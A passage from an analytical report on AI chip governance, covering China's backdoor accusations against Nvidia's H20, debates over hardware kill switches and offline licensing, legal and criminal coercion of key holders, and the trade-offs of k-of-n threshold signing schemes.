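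The regulator based its case on statements by Americans. Its notice, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, cited US lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips and US experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were already mature. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) took the remark about lawmakers as a reference to the Chip Security Act, then a new bill.

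The claim about mature technology was overstated. A chip that could support an off-switch does not necessarily have one, and nobody has publicly shown that the H20 had one.

Still, China had some reason to be suspicious. The same US debate had produced detailed plans for an off-switch, and an outsider cannot easily prove that a chip has no hidden function. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency (NSA) deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They think some states might accept a chip-security design only if those states had helped create it from the beginning.

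Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In early August it published a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, aimed as much at Washington as at Beijing. The company argued that a kill switch would help hackers and hostile governments, create a single point of failure and damage trust in US technology. It compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

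Nvidia's main historical example was the Clipper Chip, which the NSA introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping a way for the government to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government's access put users off. The Clipper Chip and offline licensing both rely on keys that the owner does not control, but a licence check need not be secret, use a network connection or let anybody read the owner's data. In much of its statement, Nvidia criticises switches that work without the user's knowledge or consent, and offline licensing would not work that way. Its point about hackers applies to open designs too, because a thief could steal the licence key.

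CNAS distinguishes good designs from bad ones partly by whom they serve. It cites Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks, as a hardware control that protects the customer's privacy and helps deter theft. An off-switch protects people other than the owner, which makes it harder to sell.

Nvidia's 2025 statement also contrasted hardware switches with "optional software features, controlled by the user". Nvidia later blurred that distinction by making Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some cloud companies. The software cannot stop a chip, so the requirement is consistent with Nvidia's opposition to kill switches, but a Chinese regulator could reasonably ask how long a feature will stay optional once the US government wants it used.

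### What Chinese buyers did next

Nvidia's shipments to China fell over the following year. In the first half of 2026 it shipped 678,000 data-centre AI chips there, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and had 34% of the market, according to figures from the research firm IDC in China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026). Those figures imply a total market of about 2 million chips, and Nvidia shipments of about 1.2 million a year earlier. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said the company's share was about 95% before the export controls.

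Most of this had causes other than fear of backdoors. IDC blamed US restrictions, competition from Chinese chips promoted by Beijing, and a rule that Chinese companies must get approval to import Nvidia's chips. The Associated Press reported in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) that Beijing had switched to encouraging domestic chips by the time Trump agreed to H200 sales. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) likewise found that permission to buy the H200 did not seem to be changing China's drive to build its own AI hardware and software. The summons may have helped Beijing justify that policy, which also had other causes.

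Chinese companies also kept buying from Nvidia where they could. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent bought its workstation chips, according to China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026), and Chinese firms had reportedly placed advance orders for more than two million of a forthcoming model. Tencent agreed to lease 100,000 Nvidia chips in South-East Asia from the US company Oracle. A leased chip is more exposed to foreign control than one in a company's own building, because its owner can cut off access. These buyers either doubted that Nvidia's chips had backdoors or cared more about getting enough computing power.

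Private buyers and their government may therefore want different things. A company short of chips may accept an off-switch, while its government worries about thousands of chips stopping at once. Beijing can block the chips by refusing import approvals, even if companies want to buy them.

The sales figures from China do not show how buyers elsewhere would respond to a real off-switch, so they leave open the question, raised in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, of whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in US technology. CNAS argues that well-designed controls could reduce the risk of supply chains moving away from the United States, because they would allow narrower export restrictions. That is plausible for a customer who could otherwise buy no American AI chip, but a customer in Brazil or India who can already buy one without a switch would see only a loss of control.

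If China builds its own supply chain, the chips made there will not carry American controls. According to Ansari, the strongest hardware controls would take years to develop and spread, and over roughly the same period chipmaking may become too dispersed for them to reach most chips. A control that scared buyers away would speed up that dispersal.

### The case for building the controls anyway

Aarne and Petrie concede that a global system for controlling compute would have "significant potential for abuse", and that some versions would give governments power they could use for their own ends. But they think major governments will adopt such a system only if they become convinced that some AI is as powerful and dangerous as nuclear technology. A government that believed this would seek control whether or not suitable chips existed, and the United States already restricts and monitors exports.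 They therefore argue that the realistic alternative to FlexHEG is cruder control by individual governments.

They then list ways to make the hardware version less open to abuse:

- Participating states would limit the system to genuine threats to international security, and could write protections into their laws or constitutions.
- Only specialised AI chips would have the power to enforce rules. Phones and personal computers would not.
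- An agreement could rely on verification alone. Chip owners would know what they were being asked to prove and could refuse, and nobody could use the mechanism to stop their work.
- Where chips did enforce rules, several states would have to consent to a change. Where chips needed licences, one from any of several major states could be enough, so no state could shut down a rival's chips alone.
- Chips could always allow small jobs and approved models, even if the authority turned hostile.

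In 2024, CNAS made the related argument that if a chip could block particular uses or users, the government would have less need for broad export bans that hurt US companies. Alexander adds that some intrusive rules have already taken effect with little protest. By his account, the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers in January 2026 to check the identity of certain customers and to make sure that those customers checked their own customers.

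This argument is a strong reply to anyone who assumes that the alternative is no control at all. Its weakest step is to assume that precise controls would replace crude ones. If the US defence bill of December 2026 passes, exporters will reportedly face both chip tracking and a stricter sales ban. A government frightened enough to demand an off-switch may also want to keep its other powers.

Governments might build the system during a real emergency and under strict limits, but the chips would still be in data centres after the emergency had passed and different people were in office. A later government would only need to change the policy, which is much quicker than designing and installing new hardware.

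The multilateral safeguards also protect states better than they protect citizens. Aarne and Petrie describe a version where each chip needs a licence from the government of the country where it operates. That would ease the fear that a foreign government could switch chips off, since Brazil, for example, would control the chips in Brazil. But as they acknowledge, it would also give each government much more power over the people and companies that use chips on its territory. An opposition newspaper or university that lost its licence would have to appeal to the same government that took it away.

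## Coercion: when key holders are forced to sign or to refuse

No authority yet licenses AI chips, so none has been forced to sign or refuse. The nearest evidence comes from people and companies that held something comparable, such as a signing key, an encryption key or control over a service that others depended on. Governments have used court orders, secret notices and threats to their business against them, and criminals have used violence. This section counts a court order as coercion whether or not the court was right.

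### An order to sign iPhone software

In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered one attacker's work iPhone, and the county, which employed him and owned the phone, agreed to a search. But the FBI did not know the passcode and feared the phone would erase its data after ten wrong guesses. On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write a version of the iPhone's software without that protection, restrict it to this one phone, and sign it. Apple's signature was essential because an iPhone, like an Nvidia chip with secure boot, rejects system software that its maker has not signed.

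The judge relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders needed to enforce their other orders. Apple replied that the Act did not give the court this power, and that forcing its engineers to write code they thought dangerous violated their freedom of speech. It also argued that the work was too great a burden on a company that had no part in the crime, and estimated that it would take six to ten employees two to four weeks.

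In a footnote to its answer, the Justice Department raised the possibility of taking Apple's source code and signing key. It said it had not asked for them because it expected Apple to like that even less, but that handing them over would spare Apple's programmers the work.

The courts never settled the dispute. The day before a hearing in March, the government asked for a delay because an outside party had offered another way into the phone. A week later it said it had the data and dropped its demand. By then a magistrate judge in Brooklyn had refused a similar request in a drug case, so the two rulings conflicted.

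A licensing authority would struggle to use Apple's argument about burden. Apple would have had to write new software, whereas an authority routinely signs licences and could sign one more, or remove a company from the list of approved owners, in a few minutes. A founding law that specified when the authority may sign would give it a better defence, at least until the legislature amended the law.

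### Lavabit's encryption key

The Justice Department's footnote cited the case of Lavabit, a small Texas email company with about 400,000 users. In June 2013 a federal court ordered its owner, Ladar Levison, to let the FBI record whom one customer was communicating with. Later documents showed that the customer was Edward Snowden, who had just leaked US National Security Agency secrets. Levison eventually offered to collect the data himself for a fee, but prosecutors wanted it in real time. In July the court ordered him to hand over the private key that protected the site's traffic, and forbade him to discuss the demand.

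Levison objected that the key protected all customers' messages, including those of people not under suspicion. He first supplied it on paper, in type too small for the investigators to use. The judge then fined him $5,000 a day until he produced a usable copy. He did so two days later and closed the company the same week, telling customers he could not explain why. In April 2014 an appeals court upheld the contempt finding, largely because he had not raised his main arguments in time. It therefore did not decide whether investigators can demand a key that protects every customer's messages to watch one person.

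If a million chips trusted the same licence key, an order to hand over the key in a case against one owner could give investigators power over every chip. This is another reason to keep the key in a hardware security module that will not release it. A court could still order the authority to use the key, but the authority would keep control of its other uses.

Levison was also able to protect his customers' future messages by closing Lavabit, although they lost their email service. A licensing authority would lack that way out. If it closed in protest, every chip that needed its licences would stop, in hospitals as well as in the laboratory at the centre of the dispute, so a government would probably not believe a threat to close.

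### Britain's secret notice to Apple

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the British Home Secretary can give a company a "technical capability notice" requiring it to keep the ability to supply data. Britain used this power against Apple over Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud feature that keeps encryption keys only on customers' devices, so Apple cannot read the data even under a court order. In February 2025, after receiving a notice, Apple withdrew the feature in Britain. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) says this appears to be how Apple complied, although the details of the notice are still secret.

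According to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026), which hears cases about surveillance, the government argued in early 2025 that even the existence of Apple's claim should be kept secret. The tribunal disagreed, and in April 2025 it named the parties and the power at issue. For another year and a half the government would neither confirm nor deny that a notice existed, even though newspapers had reported it and President Trump had publicly criticised it.

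In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. The *Financial Times* reported in October that Britain had issued a new order in September. Constantin (2026) reports in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* that the demand now covers only users in the UK. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

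On 19 November 2026 the tribunal rejected the government's position and confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. The judges said that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about it, according to *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). They have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. The hearing on that question is due in the first half of 2027, more than two years after Apple withdrew the feature.

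The Investigatory Powers Tribunal heard most of the argument about secrecy in private. It held one part of its September hearing in public, a second without the campaign groups that had brought a related claim, and a third without Apple. A barrister acting for the tribunal argued for whichever side was excluded. Two members of the US Congress wrote to the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the Vice President and the Attorney General, but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress.

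Apple's customers could see that something had changed because a feature disappeared. But if a key holder signed a licence under a secret order, the chip would start as usual and the signature would look like any other. Suppose two rival states agreed to halt large training runs and trusted an authority in one of them to refuse licences. If that state's government secretly ordered the authority to license a military cluster, the other state could not detect this from its own chips. A public record of every signature could expose the licence, unless the order also required the authority to leave it out.

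An order to license one cluster might be easier to keep secret than the notice to Apple, which reached the press within weeks. Apple had to take a feature away from millions of people, while a licensing order might involve only a dozen.

Diplomacy did more than law to narrow Britain's demand on Apple. Britain excluded Americans after Washington objected, although no court had found the original demand unlawful. Apple was also in a strong position because it is based in the United States and could withdraw one feature from one market. An authority with its staff, signing machine and key in London would have to obey British courts or break British law.

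### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government can also threaten a company's business. In autumn 2025 the US Department of War (the Pentagon) told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its AI model Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed, mostly from undisputed evidence.

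On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, everyone affiliated with it, and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

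One threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, and the other that it was essential to national security. The California judge took this contradiction as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. She also noted that on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its letter, a senior official emailed the company's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

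Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Department of War had issued its designations under two laws, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August the California court found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond first. The judge said the department remained free to choose another supplier. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's job and that he had stayed within his powers, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

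The California judge saw the designation as retaliation for speech, while Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes it to the company's refusal of contract terms. The judges also differed over how much distrust of a supplier can justify. At the May hearing in Washington, a judge who later joined the majority called the model "a fundamental black box", while the eventual dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, sharply criticized Hegseth's decision, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In California the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

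On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argued on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018.

The pressure did not get Anthropic to sign, but the company told the D.C. Circuit that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The Pentagon could also turn to other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of the break. If only one authority could license a country's chips, a government that needed its signature could not go elsewhere and would have more reason to keep pressing.

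A licensing authority that renewed licences every week could also stop the Pentagon's chips during a war, which Anthropic could not do with Claude. The Pentagon's memorandum warned that the company might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. But the evidence in California showed that Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, and could not change or shut down a model once the department had it. Anthropic's two restrictions were only promises in a contract.

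Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the government's case without assuming that the supplier is hostile. He argues that the California ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of a product the military depends on. That argument is stronger for a chip that needs regular permission to run. A defence ministry would probably demand an exemption before buying any, and Buterin's worry about exempt militaries would then come true.

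### The prosecutor's email account

Governments can also force refusals, and sanctions do this without a separate order for each one. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The sanctions prohibited American people and companies from providing him with services, under threat of fines or prison. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider.

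Microsoft denied that it had ever stopped or suspended its services to the ICC, and said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned prosecutor. The statement did not make clear who disconnected him. If the court did so to protect its other accounts, Microsoft did not refuse service, but the prosecutor still lost his account because of the sanctions. In October 2025 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source product.

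In April 2025, Microsoft promised European governments that it would go to court against any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It might lose, and until the case was decided it would have to obey the order unless a judge put the order on hold.

An international chip-licensing body that employed Americans or rented servers from an American company would face a similar problem. If the United States sanctioned a chip owner, the American staff might break the law by renewing that owner's licence. The body's own rules might require it to treat all owners alike, but its American employees could go to prison for following them. Placing keys in several countries would help only if the other signers could approve the licence without the Americans.

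Sanctions can also have effects beyond what the law requires. A supplier that is unsure whether a service is legal may drop the customer rather than risk prosecution. A chip owner might therefore lose its licences, and its chips would stop working, even though no official had asked for that. The owner might have nobody to sue except a supplier that was trying to obey the law.

### Threats against people who hold keys

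Evidence on threats to individuals comes mainly from cryptocurrency, where anyone with the private key can usually move the money and nobody can reverse the payment. *Investigating Wrench Attacks* (Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues, 2024) is the first comprehensive study of physical attacks on cryptocurrency owners. The term "wrench attack" comes from a web comic in which two criminals plan to threaten the owner of encrypted data with a $5 wrench instead of trying to break the encryption.

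The researchers found 105 such attacks in news reports from December 2014 to October 2023. Of these, 70 succeeded, 29 failed and 6 had no reported outcome, so about 71% of the attacks with a known outcome succeeded. Murder was the main crime in six cases. Corrupt police officers or other law-enforcement agents took part in five. The researchers also interviewed ten victims and experts, who described 11 more attacks, only two of which had been reported to the police.

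Victims with more experience or better knowledge of security were no safer. The yearly count of attacks peaked at 25 in 2021, when Bitcoin's price reached a record, so attacks may become more common as keys become more valuable. But the peak also followed the end of Covid lockdowns, and reporters may pay more attention to cryptocurrency when prices are high.

In *$5 Wrench Attacks* (2025), a July update on Bentham's Gaze, members of the same team warned that attacks had risen rapidly since their paper. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) treats physical coercion as a separate and emerging threat, because the failure lies with people and buildings even when the software works as intended.

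The 71% figure should not be used as an estimate for a licensing authority. News reports miss most attacks that victims keep quiet about, and nobody knows how many owners were at risk. Most victims were private individuals, while officials could work in guarded buildings with police protection. A robber can keep stolen cryptocurrency, but a licence obtained by threats would last about a week, and the robber would need thousands of licences and a cluster to use them on. A signature on altered firmware would be worth more, because the change could last for years.

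Some of the differences make an official's position worse. A government that wants a forbidden training run could threaten officials for much longer than a gang could, and could also threaten their relatives abroad. The cryptocurrency studies do not cover such threats. They also do not cover forced refusals, since robbers gain nothing by blocking a payment. An attacker who wants to stop a rival's chips might only need to frighten an official into doing nothing.

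Knowing how to protect a key does not protect its holder from coercion, and this is the finding most likely to apply to AI chips. If a rule required more than one person to approve a licence, a threatened official could truthfully say that they were unable to comply.

### Lawful orders and slow courts

The governments in these cases had a serious argument that companies should not make these decisions. In November 2026 a British spokesperson said that decisions about public safety should be made by elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies", as Martin reports. Hegseth had said much the same about Anthropic in February. Apple and Anthropic could reply that they understood their products' dangers better than officials did. The public has not clearly sided with the companies. In a Pew survey of February 2016, 51% of Americans said Apple should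 unlock the San Bernardino phone and 38% said it should not.

A design that made every forced signature impossible would be dangerous because no court could overrule the authority that holds the keys. Suppose the authority refused a university's licences because an official disliked the university's politics, and a judge ordered it to sign. The order would be coercion, but it would also be the remedy the university deserved.

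The procedure for issuing and contesting an order therefore matters. Apple could read the San Bernardino order, publish its objections and argue them before it had to sign anything. Levison was under a gag order while he fought Lavabit's case. Anthropic got a hearing only after it was penalized, which is partly why it won in California.

Even a fair court ruling can come too late when chips need frequent licence renewals. Anthropic waited six months for the California judgment. In that time, an authority issuing weekly licences would have made 26 renewal decisions, and a cluster of 20,000 H100s running at full speed could have reached the old US reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations about three times over. Courts can issue temporary orders much faster, but the D.C. Circuit still took four weeks to refuse Anthropic one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's dates.

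The authority's rules would therefore have to specify what happens to disputed chips while a case is pending. If the chips keep running, a company can finish a dangerous model before it loses in court. If they stop, a government can ruin a company with an order that a judge later finds unlawful. As a compromise, the authority could license the chips for running existing models and small jobs, but not for large training runs, until the court decides. Some published designs could enforce that restriction, but a licence that only counts clock cycles could not.

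## Requiring several independent signatures

Under k-of-n signing, a licence is valid only if at least k of the n key holders sign it. When k is two or more, an attacker gains little by threatening one official, who cannot issue a licence alone. If the rule is two of three, a thief has to steal two keys, a blackmailer has to coerce two holders, and one holder can lose a key without stopping any chips. But the rule protects the system only if the holders are independent of one another, because three officials who answer to the same minister may all give way at once.

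### Many signatures or one

A chip can require several signatures by counting them. Petrie and Aarne give a short program that does this for FlexHEG rule updates. The device stores a list of authorised signers and their public keys. When an update arrives with a bundle of signatures, the device computes the update's digest and goes through the signatures one at a time. It skips signatures from anyone who is not on the list or whom it has already counted, and checks the rest against the stored keys. It accepts the update once it has counted k valid signatures, and rejects it if it runs out of signatures first.

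The system must check for repeated signatures, because otherwise one holder could sign three times. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a similar rule in software for halting AI agents, with three signers and 1,000 messages in each of seven scenarios. The software rejected every message that was one signature short of the required two or three. It also caught attempts to count the same key twice. The test shows that a program can count signatures correctly, but it does not show whether real signers would all yield to the same pressure.

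Alternatively, the holders can jointly make one signature from shares of a single key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir laid the groundwork in *How to Share a Secret* (1979), which shows how to divide a secret number among n people so that any k of them can recover it and any smaller group learns nothing about it.

The private key 7 from the toy RSA example can be split among three holders so that any two can recover it. The dealer draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 5x, and gives each holder one point on it: 12 at x = 1, 17 at x = 2 and 22 at x = 3. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key. One point does not help, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. To require three of n holders, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Real schemes work with remainders after division by a very large prime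 number.

With Shamir's method, someone has to reconstruct the key to sign anything, and can then keep a copy. Threshold signatures avoid this problem. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes them as letting a set minimum number of holders produce a signature without any of them reconstructing the key.

The toy example shows how this is possible. Suppose all three holders must sign, and their shares, 2, 4 and 1, add up to the key, 7. The digest is still 4.

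- One holder computes 4² = 16.
- Another computes 4⁴ = 256, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 25.
- The last computes 4¹ = 4.
- Anyone can multiply the results: 16 × 25 × 4 = 1,600, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33.

The authority produced the same signature, 16, when it had the whole key, so chip 4417 would accept it as usual, although nobody added the shares together. To let any two of three holders sign, the shares can be Shamir's points, which the holders multiply by publicly known numbers. For instance, the holders of 12 and 17 use 2 × 12 and −17, which add up to 7.

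The method affects who can see the signing rule and who can change it. If the chip counts separate signatures, the rule is stored in the chip. A rival state that inspects the chip can read whose keys it accepts, and each permission shows who signed. Replacing a key holder requires updating every chip.

With a joint signature, the chip stores one ordinary public key, and the rule about who must sign depends only on how the holders divided the private key. They can replace a holder by issuing new shares, without changing the chips. That would suit Petrie's embedded off-switches, whose public key is permanent. But an outsider cannot tell from the signature whether two states made it together or one state made it alone, having secretly kept the whole key. Old shares also remain dangerous after a replacement, because enough of them together can still produce valid signatures.

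Separate signatures protect better against forgery because each holder can use a different algorithm. A forger who had broken one algorithm could imitate only the holders who used it. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026) describes a design in which members approve an operation with ordinary signatures. They could move to NIST's post-quantum methods just by changing their keys, and some could move before others. A thief who stole enough signing keys would satisfy any rule that counts signatures, so the design also requires members to combine Shamir-style shares into a seal that is valid only for that operation.

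Joint signing is harder to move to post-quantum methods. *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* (2026) cites several schemes for making joint signatures with ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards. Another of those standards is hash-based, and the paper also cites "Threshold signing for standard hash-based signatures is expensive".

Both methods add work. With 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, embedded off-switches would need two billion signatures a day. Requiring three separate signatures on each licence would raise that to six billion, and every block would have to check all three. With joint signatures, each block would still check only one signature per licence, but the key holders would have to cooperate to produce each of the two billion.

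### The arithmetic of k-of-n

Suppose that in some period each of n holders fails with probability p, and that no failure makes another more likely. The chance that at least k of them fail is

P = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, added up from j = k to j = n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j holders out of n. If failing means signing something forbidden, this is the chance of a wrongful signature, because k willing holders are enough.

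Wrongful refusals block a permission that needs k signatures when n − k + 1 holders refuse, because only k − 1 are left to sign. The chance of a blockage comes from the same formula, with n − k + 1 in place of k.

With three holders and p = 0.1, the probability that exactly two fail is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, because there are three possible pairs. The probability that all three fail is 0.001. Under a two-of-three rule, the chance of a wrongful signature is therefore 0.028. Blocking a signature also takes two refusals, so the chance of that is the same.

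| Rule | Wrongful signature | Blockage |
|---|---|---|
| One holder alone | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| One of three | 0.271 | 0.001 |
| Two of three | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Three of three | 0.001 | 0.271 |

Requiring all three signatures makes a wrongful signature 100 times less likely than with a single holder, but makes a blockage nearly three times as likely. Accepting any one of the three does the reverse. Requiring two of the three makes both failures less likely than with a single holder. Larger groups can do better. With nine holders and six required signatures, the chance of a wrongful signature is about 0.00006 and the chance of a blockage is about 0.008.

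Nobody has measured how often people who license AI chips would sign or refuse wrongly, and the two rates may differ. If each holder had a 1% chance of signing wrongly and a 20% chance of refusing wrongly, a three-of-three rule would almost never produce a wrongful approval but would block lawful work 49% of the time. A two-of-three rule would block lawful work about 10% of the time, with a 0.03% chance of a wrongful approval.

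Adding holders under a majority rule also raises the risk of failure if each holder is more likely than not to fail. If each fails independently with probability 0.6, a two-of-three rule fails with probability 0.648, compared with 0.6 for a single holder.

### When one order reaches every signer

The figures in the table depend on independence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a single order, from a court or a president, binds all three holders and makes them sign. In the other 95% of cases they fail separately, as before. Under three of three, the chance of a wrongful signature becomes

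0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

That is about 50 times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the order. Adding more holders whom the same order can reach would barely help, since the chance would still be 5% even if ten holders all had to sign.

Shared signing is still better than relying on a single holder, who would sign wrongly with probability 0.145 under the same assumptions. But if one order can reach every signer, adding a signer it can't reach helps more than raising k, the number of signatures required.

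Signers can also fail together without a court's involvement. Three regulators in three countries could buy the same model of hardware security module, with the same flaw. They could all employ American staff whom US sanctions would forbid to renew a licence. They could all act on the same report about a training run, so one false report would mislead all three. The volume of licences would probably require the signers to automate their decisions, and they might then copy one another's list of approved owners. An intruder who edited the original list would then obtain every signature without approaching any of the signers.

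Rival governments are the obvious choice of signers if no single authority should be able to order them all to sign. They would be unlikely to collude, and each would watch the others for signs of giving in to pressure. But their hostility also gives them more reasons to refuse, many of them unrelated to the danger of the work, so a scheme that relies on rivals needs a plan for when one will not sign.

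### Shared start switches and shared licences

Sastry and colleagues propose that several parties share the "start switch" for the riskiest training runs and the largest jobs that run finished models. The chips would start a workload only after every party had signed it. Within one country, the signers might include regulators, independent auditors or an international body, so long as each had reason to judge the risk accurately. Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and say only extreme scenarios might justify it.

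Because the parties sign a workload rather than a chip, they need some information about the workload, which could include trade secrets or private information about individuals. Each extra signer adds to the risk of a leak, whatever the value of k. If each of three signers has an independent 10% chance of leaking the details, the chance of at least one leak is 27%, even under a two-of-three rule. Sastry and colleagues want to limit carefully what signers see, and they suggest research on zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a developer might prove that a run stays below a limit on computation without showing the model's design.

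A start switch also does not control what happens after a run begins. Large clusters break down and restart, and developers correct their programs during a run. If the signatures cover the exact program, every correction needs a new round of approval, but if they cover a looser description, the developer can change the work after the signers have seen it.

In offline licensing, permission expires, so signers get repeated chances to reconsider. Petrie suggests requiring signatures on each licence from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two-thirds, in case somebody steals one regulator's key. He notes that the choice is only partly technical, because it also depends on which organisations are responsible for regulating AI chips.

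Sharing the licence key among several signers does not protect the chipmaker's firmware key, which can be used to remove the licence check. Suppose any two of three regulators can sign a licence, and the maker alone controls the firmware. If each party fails independently with probability 0.1, the chance of forbidden work getting through by either route is 1 − (0.972 × 0.9), or about 0.125. Most of that risk comes from the maker, so adding 20 more regulators could not bring it below 0.1.

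*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* leaves licences to one central authority and mentions joint authorisation by several parties only for releasing a locked model. This would protect the release decision, which is harder to reverse than a licensing decision, but the central authority could still stop chips on its own.

### Three signatures a week

Vitalik Buterin proposes that three international bodies sign each week for every industrial AI chip at once. He uses the strictest possible rule, which requires all three signatures. He wants to limit everyone equally, unlike export controls, which he thinks rest on trusting one side and not the other.

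In most of the designs, a missing signature is a fault. Buterin wants the world to be able to pause AI when there are signs of a catastrophe, so in his design withholding a signature is how the pause starts. Requiring all three signatures lets any one body start it, including the one without military ties. If two signatures were enough, the other two bodies could keep the chips running without that body's agreement.

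Requiring all three bodies to sign every week creates a high risk that the chips stop by accident. Suppose that each body fails to sign in one week out of a hundred, because of a power cut, a lost key or a budget dispute. A year of operation requires 156 signatures, and the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁶, or about 79%. A two-of-three rule would reduce the risk of an accidental stop to about 1.5%, but two bodies would then have to agree to pause the chips.

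Buterin argues that the capability to pause chips would do developers little harm until somebody used it. That is true only if the signatures arrive reliably. A grace period of two or three weeks would cover most accidental delays in signing, but it would delay a real pause by just as long. Buterin also sees a benefit in the need to go online every week, because the inconvenience would discourage governments from extending the scheme to home computers.

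### FlexHEG's approvers

An early *flex HEGs memo* (2024) already suggested firmware that several parties would renew through periodic updates, using multiple signatures. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of the FlexHEG report, work out how this might operate between states. They call the parties whose signatures are needed "approvers", and expect them to be major states or blocs. Their basic rule has three parts:

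- All approvers must sign any change to the rules that chips enforce. The factory stores their public keys in each guarantee processor when it assembles the device.
- Every version of the rules expires on a date that the version itself specifies, perhaps after three months. The chip then locks down unless its owner has installed a newer version.
- Some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, can extend the life of the current version.

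The expiry dates stop owners from ignoring new rules. Aarne and Petrie would let the first versions last as little as a month, so that the approvers could fix mistakes quickly, and would lengthen the period as the system became more stable.

Suppose the approvers are the United States, China and a bloc of smaller states, and that version 7 of the rules expires on 31 March. In February, the United States and China agree on version 8, which lowers the limit on training runs. The bloc refuses to sign, so version 8 does not take effect anywhere. If there were no way to extend version 7, every chip in the system would lock down at the end of March. But if a majority of approvers can extend the existing rules, the United States and China can renew version 7 until the end of June, so the bloc cannot shut down the chips by refusing to sign version 8.

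Requiring unanimity also limits how strict the rules can be, because any approver can block a new restriction. The most risk-tolerant approver therefore decides how much risk the system accepts. Adding approvers makes it harder for one group to abuse the system, but it also slows agreement and is likely to bring in an approver that tolerates even more risk. Countries that aren't approvers may see little reason to join, so Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a bloc of smaller states act as one approver.

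For operating licences, they mention the opposite arrangement, in which a licence from any one of several major states is enough. The two choices are consistent because a missing signature has different effects in each case. If a new rule goes unsigned, the old one can continue, so requiring every signature mostly protects the status quo. But a chip stops without a licence, so requiring every state to sign licences would let each state shut down the chips of all the others. Petrie and colleagues also mention licences that all or a majority of a set of governments must sign, to increase international accountability. Any one government could stop the chips if all had to sign, while at least half would have to refuse if only a majority were needed.

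### Hostages and collusion

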